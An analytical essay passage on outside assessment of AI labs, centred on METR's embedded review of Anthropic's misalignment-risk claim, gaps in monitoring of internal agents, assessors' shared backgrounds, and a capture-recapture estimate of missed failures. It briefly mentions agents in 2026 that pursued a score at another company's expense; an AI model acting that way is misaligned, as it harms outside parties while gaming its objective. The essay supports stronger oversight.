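Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners act for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is a non-profit that works inside Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish its findings.

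In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

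The two organisations therefore reached the same answer for different reasons, and the reasons matter more for the future. A model that is safe because it is well aligned may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough, that reassurance weakens as the company improves the model.

METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, after seeing material that the company had left out of the public version. The hidden passages changed an expert's opinion, which is a good argument for inside access and a reason to worry about redactions. METR separately reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

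### Would different assessors find different failures?

METR's review shows that assessors from the AI safety community can be tough on a company. But the disagreement was about the size of a risk that Anthropic had already listed, so the review doesn't show whether such assessors would notice a risk that nobody had listed.

The assessors and the companies have close ties. METR grew out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and the committee with the final say on safety decisions. Apollo Research is best known for studying whether models scheme, and Goodfire for interpretability. None of the four assessors at OpenAI is known mainly for work on discrimination, labour or energy use.

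A review can look more complete than it is when the company's staff and the outside assessors have had the same training. Suppose the company finds 20 failures in a model, and assessors working separately find 15, of which 12 are the same. A standard method for counting animals estimates the total as 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. The two groups have found 23 between them, so about two should remain unfound. But the method assumes the groups search independently. If both have learned to look for deception and neither looks for emotional dependence, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

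Kroll and colleagues think the AI safety community's categories are too narrow, and they reject its focus on disasters caused by hypothetical future systems. The events of 2026 make the second criticism harder to accept. Safety researchers had predicted the kind of danger posed by agents that pursued a score at another company's expense. People with different training might have taken that danger less seriously, so companies have good reason to bring in METR as an outside assessor.

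New categories wouldn't be enough either. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare program that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. American hospitals spend less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed it because of the proxy they chose.

To find out how much an assessor's background matters, the companies could give a clinical psychologist, an aviation safety engineer and a discrimination lawyer the same access as METR's staff, ask them all to list failures independently, and compare the lists. OpenAI already knows how to recruit people from outside the field, having worked with clinicians on its mental health tests. Those clinicians helped with a harm the company had already decided to measure, but an embedded assessor could look for harms the company had not chosen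 to measure.
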